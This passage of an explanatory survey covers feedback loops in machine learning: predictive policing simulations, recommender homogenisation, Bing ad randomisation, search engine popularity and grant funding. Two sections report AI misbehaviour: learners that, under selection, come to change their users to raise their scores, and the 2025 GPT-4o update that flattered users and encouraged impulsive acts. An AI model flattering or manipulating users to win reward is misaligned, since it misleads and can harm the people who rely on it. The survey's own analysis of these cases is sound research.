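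The bias can also favour a worse answer. In one of Kim and Barke's simulations, fully right answers earned a reward of 1 and half-right answers earned 0.5, but the guidance was biased towards the half-right ones. At the start, half-right answers had an effective reward of 2.15, compared with 0.46 for fully right ones. Training settled on half-right answers and stayed there, while the same procedure without the bias went on to find fully right ones. The simulation used exact averages, so the half-right answers' early advantage came from the guidance and not from luck.

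Weighting each sampled answer by $\pi(x)/q(x)$, a form of inverse probability weighting, removes the bias from the average update, but single updates may still be far from that average. In another simulation, the unguided model gave fully right answers about 60% of the time and the guided one about three times in 100,000. Such an answer almost never appeared in a guided batch, and when it did, it counted 20,000 times as much as it would have without the weighting. Kim and Barke ran each version 256 times. All the unguided runs reached an average reward of at least 0.9. Of the guided and corrected runs, more than 80% fell short with batches of 16, and 5.5% still did with batches of 256. Every run started from the same model and had the same expected update at the outset, so success depended on whether and when the rare answer turned up.

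## Simulations of predictive policing and recommenders

Nobody knows how many of a city's crimes go unrecorded, so researchers can't measure exactly how inaccurate police records are. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true crime rate of every district and can compare it with what the software learns. The researcher can also rerun the same city with different random events. But the researcher has to assume how patrols, crimes and records affect each other, so a strong feedback loop in the results may only reflect those assumptions.

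### Two districts and one officer

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will occur, and police send patrols there. The crimes those patrols find are then added to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with an urn. One officer covers two districts, and the urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Each day, a randomly drawn ball decides where the officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that colour. This is Pólya's urn, except that no ball is added on days when the officer finds nothing. The goal is to divide patrols between the districts in proportion to the crime that actually occurs in each.

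If the two districts have the same crime rate, the officer's time settles into a random split between them. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a visit to A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11%, B eventually gets all the patrols, although its fair share is 52%.

B's share of the patrols would grow very slowly. The districts behave like the two ads in the system that ranked by total clicks, so A's records grow roughly as the 10/11 power of B's. If both districts start with 100 records, B gets 90% of the patrols only once it has about three trillion records. In practice, the starting records and early luck would decide the split, as with the nearly equal ads.

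The loop is faster when crime rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with figures for drug crime in Oakland, California. The busiest district started with 609 recorded incidents, the second busiest with 379 and a randomly chosen one with 7. Their estimated true rates were much closer, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. Each record had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate software that uses only recent data. Over 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the busiest district whether it was paired with the second busiest or the randomly chosen one.

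They report similar results when records never expire, but the urn's average drift suggests the process would be much slower. Between the busiest district and its nearest rival, the busiest district's share of patrols would rise from 62% to about 94% in 1,000 days with expiry, but only to about 70% without it. Expiry keeps the total number of records small, so each new find changes the odds more.

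### Crimes that residents report

Police also learn of crimes from residents, who can call from either district wherever the officer happens to be. Let $x$ be A's share of the records, $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the true crime rates, $w$ the weight of the officer's finds and $1-w$ the weight of residents' reports. The chance that the next record comes from A is then

$$f(x) = \frac{\lambda_A\,(wx + 1 - w)}{\lambda_A\,(wx + 1 - w) + \lambda_B\,(w(1-x) + 1 - w)}.$$

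If any reports are included, this curve crosses the diagonal only once, so the shares end at the same point wherever they start. Early luck then has no lasting effect, but the final split still exaggerates the difference between the districts. The table gives the busier district's share for the two Oakland pairings. Its figures for finds and reports together come from this formula with equal weights.

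| Rival district | Share of records at the start | Correct share of patrols | Long-run share, finds only | Long-run share, finds and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second busiest | 62% | 56.7% | 100% | 60% |
| Randomly chosen | 99% | 61.0% | 100% | 66% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reports do not remove the error. But in these examples, reports reduce it from about 40 percentage points to between 3 and 5. The weight given to reports determines how fast an unlucky start fades. With equal crime rates and equal weights, the total number of records must grow to about 2.8 times its earlier size to halve an imbalance. If reports have only a tenth of the weight, it must grow to about 45 times its earlier size.

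### Discarding some of the finds

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction in which the program draws a second ball whenever the officer finds a crime, and records the crime only if that ball has the other district's colour. Suppose A gets 90 of every 100 patrols, and a patrol in either district finds a crime 10% of the time. On average, the officer finds 9 crimes in A and 1 in B. The program keeps 10% of the finds in A and 90% of those in B, so it records an average of 0.9 crimes from each district. In general, if A gets a share $x$ of the patrols and the true crime rates are $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, A gains a record with probability $x\lambda_A(1-x)$ and B with probability $(1-x)\lambda_B x$. The ratio of new records therefore equals the ratio of true crime rates.

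This is a version of inverse probability weighting that discards records instead of reweighting them. Like other versions, it would not correct for officers who found more crime per visit in districts they expected to be dangerous. When the data also include residents' reports, the program filters only the crimes the officer found. In the simulations, the urns then approached the correct shares.

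Ensign and colleagues applied the same filter to the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sells predictive policing software. The algorithm borrows a model of earthquake aftershocks. It predicts the crime rate of area $r$ at time $t$ as

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega(t-t_i)},$$

where $\mu_r$ is the area's background rate and $t_i$ are the times of its recorded crimes. Each crime raises the forecast by an amount that depends on $\theta$ and fades at the rate $\omega$. They ran 300 simulated years, retraining on the previous 180 days of records. Without the filter, the patrol shares differed wildly between runs that had started from the same data, which is direct evidence of luck. With the filter, they fluctuated around the correct values, though still with a lot of noise.

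### Oakland's drug arrests

The Oakland figures came from an earlier study by Lum and Isaac, *To predict and serve?* (2016), which compared drug arrests with an estimate of where drug users lived. They made the estimate by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread widely across Oakland, but arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

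They then gave PredPol's algorithm the police records and let it choose targets for every day of 2011. It would have sent patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. In this first result, the algorithm reproduced the pattern of past arrests without any feedback, since the simulated patrols added nothing to the data.

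To simulate the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would observe 20% more crime in targeted areas, and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. The predicted gap in crime between targeted and other areas then grew larger than in the run without the extra crimes. This shows that the algorithm does not correct for its own influence on the data. The 20% figure was an assumption, so the simulation is not evidence that patrols in Oakland would have found that much more crime.

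The comparison with drug use also has a weak point. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's own summary, notes that the comparison assumes drug users commit drug crimes where they live. If dealing and public drug use happen mostly in a few places, some of the concentration in arrests could reflect where drug crime actually happens. But drug crime would have to be extremely concentrated to explain a factor of 200.

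### The Los Angeles trial

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, replied with data from a randomised field trial. They object that most place-based systems learn from crimes that victims report, such as burglary, not from drug arrests, so any loop would lead police towards places where residents ask for help. They concede that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use data on arrests or on crimes where officers have more discretion.

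The trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The boxes came from either the algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random each day, and the officers did not know which. The ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40).

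With the algorithm, arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled from 102 to 208 in the Southwest division and rose by more than two-thirds in the other two. But the algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third. Total arrests in each division did not rise significantly.

The samples are too small to rule out a substantial change in who was arrested. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17. According to a published disclosure, two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, co-founded PredPol and were among its directors.

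More importantly, the design could hardly have detected a loop that builds up over time. Days were randomly assigned to the algorithm or the analysts in the same streets, so whatever one day's patrols added to the crime records was available to both afterwards. A gradual distortion would therefore have affected both. The trial tested the immediate effect of the algorithm's maps on arrests, not the effect of patrol data on later forecasts, which Lum and Isaac simulated.

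### When patrols reduce recorded crime

The simulations assume that more police means more recorded crime, but patrols may also deter crime. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) measured this in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019, the police added two kinds of burglary to the forecasts, which changed the boxes on officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes officers had seen with similar ones they no longer saw.

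Putting boxes on the map reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes. It may also have increased recorded traffic incidents, which depend heavily on officers' choices. The direction of the loop therefore depends on which data the software learns from. Learning from burglaries may lower its forecast for an area after successful patrols, while learning from traffic offences may raise it. Jabri also found that racial gaps in arrests widened for traffic incidents and serious violent crime, so a loop that corrects its forecasts can still have unequal effects.

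Data from victims' reports has its own errors. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which districts differed in how often victims went to the police. The software predicted too few hot spots in districts where people reported less, whatever the true crime rate. This error would last even without a feedback loop, because more data from the same residents would have the same gaps.

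Semsar and colleagues also describe a simulation by Chapman and colleagues (2022), who generated crimes uniformly at random, so that no area was more prone to crime than any other, and sent police to the 10 areas that PredPol's algorithm ranked highest. Clear hot spots appeared within 48 simulated days, but none formed when the researchers removed the feedback. Chapman and colleagues blame the theory of crime behind the algorithm, but Semsar and colleagues point out that the limit of 10 areas may have been enough to create the hot spots. Sending police only to the top-ranked areas turns small chance differences in crime into large differences in police attention.

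Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days in Baltimore, starting from the city's real crime records. They assumed that each officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting any crime there, so $k$ officers detect it with probability $1-0.5^k$. Two officers therefore detect 75% of crimes and three detect 87.5%. In some settings, residents also reported 40% of crimes. The study compared PredPol's algorithm with traditional hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crime is densest.

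Patrols became more concentrated under all the methods. PredPol's algorithm had the highest average accuracy in 7 of 8 settings and the smallest racial gap in police presence in 5. But its bias grew quickly, so Semsar and colleagues warn that it might do worse over a longer period. By one measure, a hot-spot map based on a single month of data diverged even faster. In some settings the loop pushed more police towards white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

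The Baltimore study therefore weakens the idea that replacing the software with older methods would remove the feedback loop. It provides little evidence about luck, because Semsar and colleagues averaged the results for each setting over 20 runs. If half the runs had concentrated police in one neighbourhood and half in another, the average could have looked fairly even.

### Recommenders and their users

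A recommender, such as the software that suggests films on a streaming site, also learns from choices it has influenced. Mansoury and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated this with a public collection of film ratings. In each round, the recommender offered each simulated user a list of films, the user chose one, and the recommender retrained on the results. The recommended films became more popular on average and less varied. The effects were generally stronger for women, who were a minority in the data, so the recommender's estimate of their tastes moved further from its starting point than its estimate of men's tastes did.

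The rule for choosing films explains much of this. Simulated users choose only from their lists, so a film on nobody's list cannot gain any new choices. Real users also search for films and hear about them from friends. The rule resembles the exposure condition that produced lock-in in van de Rijt's experiment.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) gave simulated users true preferences, so they could measure whether recommendations served those users. They measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number either had consumed. If each consumes 10 items, sharing 5 gives an overlap of 5/15, or 33%, and sharing 8 gives 8/12, or 67%. Some overlap is desirable between people with similar tastes, so the baseline was what users would have chosen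 with full knowledge of their preferences. Retraining the recommender on behavior it had already influenced made users more alike than this baseline without making them better off.

That model keeps users' tastes fixed, whereas *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang et al., 2019) models interest in an item as changing with exposure. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo et al., 2023) summarises the results: a recommender with perfect knowledge of its users made their interests degenerate quickly, while more randomness and a larger pool of items slowed the process. More accurate predictions would therefore not solve the problem.

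In a minimal version of such a model, let $z$ be a user's interest in a topic, and let the chance of a click be $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each click raises $z$ by 0.1 and each ignored suggestion lowers it by 0.1. Interest therefore tends to grow when the click rate is above 50% and fade when it is below. A user who starts with a click rate of 55% and keeps seeing the topic still has a 26% chance of permanently losing interest through early bad luck. A user who starts at 30% has a less than 1% chance of ending up keen.

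The user's taste really has changed, so the final click rate is accurate, unlike a false record of crime. But the result depends on an assumption about memory. If interest also moves back towards neutral by more than 5% of its distance from neutral after each suggestion, the two extremes disappear and click rates settle near 50%. The simulation can't be used to determine whether people's interests fade that fast.

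### Learners that profit from changing their users

In these models, the recommender changes its users as a side effect. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that come to cause such changes because doing so raises their score.

For example, suppose an honest headline gets 5 clicks today. A sensational one gets 4, but makes readers click 3 more times tomorrow, whatever they see then. A learner that aims only for today's clicks should choose the honest headline. Now suppose the company runs many learners, each with its own readers, and every month replaces the worst with copies of the best. Learners that choose sensational headlines average 7 clicks a day instead of 5, so the copying selects them, even though no learner's objective includes tomorrow's clicks.

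Krueger and colleagues tested for this with simple tasks in which one action lowers reward now and raises it in the next round. Adding an outer loop of selection could make learners choose that action, and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also chose it in some cases. In a simulated recommender, strong outer loops improved performance partly by changing which users the system had.

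The proposed remedy is to move the learners between groups of users. In the headline example, a learner that makes readers more eager then passes the 3 extra clicks to whichever learner gets those readers next. All learners receive the same number of extra clicks on average, so none gains an advantage by changing its readers, and the honest headline wins again, though the readers may still change.

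Early luck matters less here than in the urn models. If changing the users increases a learner's reward, selection will tend to favour doing so from many different starting points. As in CoastRunners, more exploration may only help the learner discover this strategy sooner.

### The lock-in hypothesis

People increasingly learn from language models, which themselves learn from people's writing. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can entrench existing beliefs, reduce their diversity and perhaps make false ones permanent. They support this with a mathematical model, simulations in which language models act as users, and records of real conversations.

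The danger comes from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a community receives one new observation a day, and a model summarises everything known so far. If people recognise that the summary adds no new evidence, the first ten observations matter less and less. But if each day they mistake it for fresh evidence, worth 10% of all the evidence to date, the weight of the old evidence grows by 10% a day while each new observation still counts once. The first ten observations' share of the total weight then never falls below 61%, so if they were misleading by chance, later evidence can never fully correct the error.

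People could avoid this by tracking where a belief came from. Developers could help by separating text that people wrote independently from text that repeats a model's output, though this is difficult once the two have mixed. Early observations would also lose their influence, despite the double counting, if the number of independent observations grew by more than 10% a day.

In the real conversations, Qiu and colleagues found that diversity dropped after new GPT versions came out and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or tasks. A drop in diversity also does not show that a false belief has become permanent.

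*On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also simulated a recommender's users, with 1,000 language-model agents based on the profiles of real film raters. When the recommender retrained on the agents' choices, its suggestions covered fewer genres. The agents can give reasons for their choices and leave when bored, so they are more flexible than simulated users that follow a fixed formula. But because they all run on one language model, they share its tendencies and may become alike more easily than a thousand people would.

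### How little real data the models use

The main criticism of this research is that most of the feedback loops it describes have appeared only in models fitted to little real data. Pedreschi and colleagues write that simulations rest on heavy assumptions and may exclude unforeseen results from the start. To observe a whole loop, researchers would need to know what the platform recommended, what users then chose, and when the platform retrained its software, for every round. Existing data usually record only the choices. Studies of live systems can sometimes detect feedback in other ways, but companies own most of the data.

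The Markup (2021) gives the same reason for the scarcity of independent studies of predictive policing, and notes that Lum and Isaac's study used none of PredPol's predictions. Lum and Isaac argue that no complete record of local crime exists, and that a health survey is a better guide to drug use than arrests, since people have less reason to hide it from a survey than from the police. They chose to study drug crime because the survey gave them something to compare police records with.

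Semsar and colleagues defend simulation as a way to test a system before a city adopts it, when there is no local experience to measure. Their contrast between Baltimore and Oakland supports testing each city separately. But to predict the size of a feedback loop, a city would first have to measure how much additional crime an extra patrol records and how much it deters. The Baltimore simulation used an assumed 50% detection rate, and its patrols deterred no crime.

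## Measurements from systems in use

A working ad system logs which ads it showed, where it put them and which ones people clicked. Those clicks depend partly on the ads and partly on where the system put them, and the log alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Bottou and colleagues used three hours of Bing searches to examine whether a strong ad at the top of the page affects clicks on the ad below it. They compared 2,000 pages on which Bing's model gave the top ad less than a 15% chance of a click with 2,000 on which it gave a higher chance. The table shows how often people clicked the second ad.

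| Estimate for the top ad | All pages | Pages with a low estimate for the second ad | Pages with a high estimate for the second ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Overall, the second ad did better below a strong ad, but it did worse there in both groups when the pages were split by the second ad's own estimate. This is probably because people who want to buy something click more on every ad, and their searches tend to produce pages with two strong ads. Splitting the pages by another variable might reverse the result again. Randomising the placement avoids this problem because the placement then doesn't depend on the user's intentions.

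### Randomising Bing's ads

Each place in the main column of Bing's results page had a reserve, a minimum score that an ad needed to appear there. Ads that fell short could still go in the sidebar. For five weeks, Bottou and colleagues multiplied each page's reserves by a new random number. The multipliers averaged 1, and 95% of them lay between 0.52 and 1.74. The experiment produced data on 22 million pages.

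With these data they could estimate what would have happened under other reserves, using a form of inverse probability weighting. Each page gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{p^*(m_i)}{p(m_i)},$$

where $m_i$ is the multiplier that the page received, $p$ is the probability density from which the system drew it, and $p^*$ is the density under the alternative. The average of clicks times weight estimates the number of clicks per page under the alternative.

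Suppose a system puts an ad in the main column on a random 100 of 1,000 pages and in the sidebar on the other 900. The main column brings 8 clicks and the sidebar 18, for a total of 26. To estimate the total if the system had used the main column half the time, we count each main-column click 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each sidebar click 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times. The estimate is 40 + 10 = 50 clicks.

The method becomes unreliable when the system has almost never tried an option. Suppose it used the main column on only 10 of 10,000 pages, so each click there counts 500 times. With the same click rates as before, the correct answer is 5%. But there is a 43% chance that the ten main-column views bring no clicks, which makes the estimate about 1%. One click raises it to 6%, and two raise it to 11%.

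Bottou and colleagues deal with this by discarding the pages with the largest weights and calculating how much the missing pages could matter. In the example, discarding the ten main-column pages leaves half of the alternative unmeasured, so its click rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 51%. A range this wide suggests that the system should use the main column more often, not just collect more pages in the same way. Similarly, if a system caught in a sampling loop has practically stopped showing an ad, reweighting its logs cannot reveal how good that ad is.

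On Bing, the researchers tested the estimates by lowering the reserves by about 18% in a second set of pages. Measurements of main-column ads, clicks and revenue per page closely matched the estimates from the first set. Compared with the ordinary system, the randomisation slightly increased the number of ads in the main column but made no significant difference to clicks or revenue.

However, the experiment measured only one pass through the feedback loop. Bottou and colleagues asked what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", and they randomised each page separately, regardless of who was searching. The same person could get a strict page and then a lenient one, so nobody had time to adapt to either. Advertisers adjust their bids over weeks, and an experimenter can't easily give them a separate control group, because each auction involves several of them.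 The experiment also didn't follow ads with lucky starts to see whether they stayed on top. Randomised placement can measure the size of the boost, and an engineer can then work out whether it is larger than the differences in merit between competing ads.

### Looking for loops nobody knows about

Bottou and colleagues knew which part of the system to randomise. But in a large company, a team may not know which other teams' programs use its predictions. Sculley and colleagues described such programs as undeclared consumers. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2014) propose a test that doesn't require a list of the possible feedback channels.

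One example is a program that predicts whether a search result is news and has learned that news gets many clicks. If the search engine features the results the program labels as news, those results get more clicks, which raises the program's confidence that they are news. Today's and tomorrow's predictions would be similar even without this loop, so a correlation between them is not evidence of the loop.

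The test adds a small random number to each prediction before the rest of the system uses it. If tomorrow's predictions depend on today's random numbers, there must be a feedback loop, because nothing else connects them. Suppose the engineers add 0.1 to a random half of the predictions and subtract 0.1 from the other half, a difference of 0.2. If tomorrow's predictions average 0.06 higher in the first half, each unit added to today's prediction adds 0.06/0.2 = 0.3 to tomorrow's. In a linear system, 30% of a lucky error then survives to the next day and 9% to the day after, so the error fades. It would last if each unit added 1 or more to the next day's prediction. Similarly, repeated retraining was certain to settle only if the data did not respond too strongly to the model.

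The precision of the test depends on how large the added noise is compared with the natural variation in the predictions:

$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{natural}}}{\sigma_{\text{added}}\,\sqrt{n}}.$$

If the natural variation is ten times as large as the added noise, 50,000 predictions give a standard error of about 0.045, which is small enough to detect a slope of 0.3 easily. The engineers can reduce the error by first using today's prediction to forecast tomorrow's. If the forecast explains three-quarters of the natural variance, the standard error halves.

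Wager and colleagues tried the method on a classifier from a working search engine, whose owners were about to connect the classifier more closely to other predictive systems. They took about 100,000 data points from old logs, used half to fit the model, and added artificial feedback to the rest according to half a dozen rules. A typical rule raised one of the classifier's inputs in the next period if that input was already high and the current prediction was above a threshold. Over five simulated periods, the method recovered the general shape of the feedback, including a jump at the threshold, although they had given the method the jump's location in advance. The average feedback was smaller than the classifier's ordinary noise.

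The pilot therefore shows that the method can find feedback of a plausible kind, but not that the search engine had any. The method would also have trouble detecting feedback when an option is already locked in, because small random changes show only how the system responds near its present state. If an ad leads by a wide margin, a slight change to its score won't take away its large type, so the test could find no feedback even though the large type keeps the ad ahead.

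### Do search engines entrench popular pages?

Search engines rank pages partly by how many other pages link to them. People find highly ranked pages more easily and then link to them, so an early lead in links could become permanent. Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, tried to find out how strong this loop was.

One study downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared the 7.8 million pages that appeared in both copies. The fifth of pages with the most links at the start received more than 70% of the new links, and the bottom 60% received practically none. The top fifth may have had an even larger share of the old links, so it was not necessarily pulling away from all the other pages. Its links increased by a smaller percentage than those of the next fifth. But the bottom 60% gained hardly any links, so these pages fell further behind.

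These figures can't show how much of the trend search engines caused, because people who only followed links would also find well-linked pages more often. Cho and Roy acknowledge this. They had no web without search engines for comparison, so they used two mathematical models. In the first, people find pages only by following links at random, and in the second, only through a search engine that ranks by popularity. A new page took 60 times as long to become popular in the second model. This figure is a prediction about two extreme cases, not a measurement.

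Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006), in *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, tested the reasoning against data on traffic. They first worked out what it implied. If people only follow links, a page's traffic $t$ should be proportional to the number $k$ of links to it. With a search engine, more links give a page a better rank $r$, and a better rank brings more clicks. From a copy of part of the web and the logs of 7 million searches on AltaVista, an early search engine, they estimated that

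$$r \propto k^{-1.1}, \qquad t \propto r^{-1.63}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t \propto k^{1.8}.$$

A page with ten times as many links should then get about 60 times as much traffic. The estimates that Cho and Roy used give an exponent of 2.25 and a ratio of nearly 180. If new links follow traffic, the exponents can be compared with the threshold for monopoly in the urn models, which is 1, and both are far above it.

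Fortunato and colleagues compared the number of links to each of 28,164 websites with traffic figures from people who had installed a browser toolbar. Traffic rose less than proportionally with links, so well-linked sites had a smaller advantage than either model predicted.

Fortunato and colleagues explain that pages compete only with other pages that match the same search. The earlier calculation had ranked every page against the whole web. In a single list of a million pages, the first would get about 6 billion times as many clicks as the last. If only ten pages match a search, the first gets about 43 times as many as the tenth, whatever their places in the overall ranking. Suppose every page has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching any given search. The most popular page then comes first on every list that includes it, but the 500th most popular also comes first on 61% of its lists, because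 none of the 499 pages above it matches. When they simulated searches with realistic list lengths, the results fitted the traffic data over four orders of magnitude.

This is a good reason to reject the factor of 60 as a description of the real web, but it doesn't establish that search engines make traffic more equal. The study compared traffic with a model of people following links at random, not with traffic on a web without search engines. People also reach sites through bookmarks or by typing an address, and the study compared a whole site's traffic with the links to its main page alone. Its simulation assumed that popular pages match no more searches than others, which is doubtful for a large encyclopedia. The journal version has a more cautious title, *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (2006).

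Within a single search, position may still matter a lot. According to *You are how (and where) you search?* (2023), a study of people's recorded web use, the top five results get around 90% of clicks, and more than 97% of search visits never go past the first page. Some of those clicks would go to the same pages in any order because they are the best matches, but finding out how many would require randomising the order. A new page is at the greatest disadvantage on a crowded topic, where every search already returns ten established rivals. A page on a topic that few others cover could do well without early luck.

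### Just above and just below the line

Sometimes a rule creates something close to a randomised experiment. For example, a funding agency may rank applicants by review score and fund those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff have almost the same scores, so small accidents of reviewing decide which of them get grants. If the two groups' careers then diverge, differences in ability are unlikely to explain it.

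Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used this design on a €2 billion Dutch programme for recent doctoral graduates. Over the next eight years, winners just above the line accumulated more than twice as much research funding as people just below it. The abstract gives a figure of €180,000 for this result but doesn't make clear whether that is the winners' total or their lead. The paper reports no evidence that the winners' achievements explain their better chances in later competitions.

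*Study*, The Scientist's news report on the paper, explains that part of the gap arose because the narrow losers applied for other grants less often. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* adds that winners had more resources to devote to applications. Modest differences in how often researchers apply and how often they succeed multiply together. In an invented example, if winners apply four times and succeed 30% of the time, while losers apply three times and succeed 20% of the time, winners average 1.2 further grants and losers 0.6.

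The losers' withdrawal is a sampling loop, much like the hot stove effect, except that the unlucky applicants remove themselves. If reviewers also treat an earlier grant as a sign of quality, that adds a measurement loop, which would need a different remedy. Hiding earlier awards from reviewers would weaken the measurement loop but would not help people who no longer apply. Inviting applicants who narrowly lost to try again would help them, though reviewers might still be impressed by their rivals' records.

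The study is strong evidence that the effects of luck can last for years in a real institution, but it covers only applicants near the funding line. Small accidents of reviewing would rarely change the result for outstanding or weak applicants, who score far from the line. This is another case in which luck matters most between nearly equal options. The harm to science is hard to judge because narrow winners and narrow losers were about equally promising. It depends on whether a winner's second grant produces less than a first grant to a narrow loser would have.

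### Popularity on a news site

Recommenders are closer to the original ad example, but a site's logs raise the same problem as Bing's, because popular items also get the most exposure. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment and also reviews recent large-scale experiments, noting that their outcomes depend heavily on the particular algorithm. This gives little support to any general rule that recommenders help or hurt popular items.

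*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports a randomised test at an established news outlet that found less concentration with personalised recommendations. The test measured popularity bias in three ways: the popularity of recommended articles, the popularity of clicked articles, and the percentage of items that were popular. All three were lower in the group with personalisation, and the daily figures showed a significant decrease. The bias was also smaller among more active readers, probably because a recommender with more information about a reader relies less on what everyone else is reading.

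In simulations by Mansoury and colleagues and by Chaney and colleagues, retraining made recommendations narrower or users more alike. These results do not conflict with the news test, because that test compared a personalised service with a less personalised one, while the simulations followed recommenders through repeated retraining. Personalisation could reduce the bias on any given day and still let it grow over a year. News articles also go out of date quickly, so an early lead has less time to matter than it would for a song or a film.

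None of these measures shows whether early luck lasts. To find out, a platform could give a random selection of new items extra exposure for a day, then compare them with other new items over several months. Muchnik and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment by upvoting randomly chosen comments. The platform would also need to record how much exposure its recommender later gave each item, to separate the crowd's influence from the software's.

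### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

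The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thought the ratings had probably increased flattery, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

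This resembles half of what Amodei and colleagues described, in that one part of the objective function overwhelmed the rest, but that part need not have amplified itself. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Only the weighting has changed, and the outcome doesn't depend on an early accident. Training again with the same weighting would probably produce flattery again.

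Flattery would be self-amplifying only if it increased its own later reward. Suppose users got so used to praise that their rating of honest answers fell from 0.5 to 0.3. If ratings made up 30% of the total reward, the honest answer's score would fall from 0.71 to 0.65, while the flattering answer's stayed at 0.69. A brief period of flattery could make flattery the better strategy from then on. For this to happen, the company would have to collect new ratings after users had adapted and train the model on them. OpenAI's account describes no such round of training, and the update was in service for less than a week.

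The case therefore looks less like the ad in larger type than like CoastRunners, where circling earned more points than racing. A loop could still have developed over later updates, because OpenAI regularly trains new versions using feedback from ChatGPT. To test for one, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one on ratings from before the flattering update and the other on ratings from after it. If the second copy flattered more, the update would have shifted the ratings toward flattery.

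The ratings also help to explain why OpenAI released the update. Before launch, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at measures that included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These users liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. Amodei and colleagues list combining several rewards as one defence, since a combination should be harder to exploit than a single reward, but they warn that a bad behaviour might affect all of the rewards in a correlated way. In OpenAI's case, the same preference for agreeable answers influenced both the training and the pre-launch check.

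### Catching broken loops in testing

Amodei and colleagues expected an obviously broken loop in an ad system to cause only a temporary loss of revenue, because engineers would catch it in testing or replace the system after bad results. Evidence from Bing partly supports this, since its engineers could randomise ad placement at little cost and accurately predict the effect of changes.

But a harmful loop may go unnoticed. With the two ads from the first example, a system without large type gets a click rate of at most 3%. One that locks in the worse ad in large type gets 4%, so a test of large type would find an improvement. The better ad in large type would get 6%, but the locked-in system never shows that combination, so the test would miss the loss. Revenue would never fall, so nobody would have a reason to investigate. The loop is "temporary" only if somebody tries the alternative.

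An ordinary test that splits users into two groups can also miss a slow feedback loop. If clicks from both groups train the same model, any distortion in that model affects both groups, so comparing the groups won't reveal it. The police trial in Los Angeles had the same weakness. Training a separate model on each group would reveal the distortion, but each model would have less data, and the test would have to last through many rounds of training. Bottou and colleagues say an ordinary controlled experiment on ads already takes a couple of months.

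GPT-4o only partly fits the optimistic view. Testing missed the problem, but the results after release were bad enough that OpenAI noticed within two days. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The response was quick, but lost revenue is a poor measure of the harm if the model encouraged people to act impulsively or made their distress worse.

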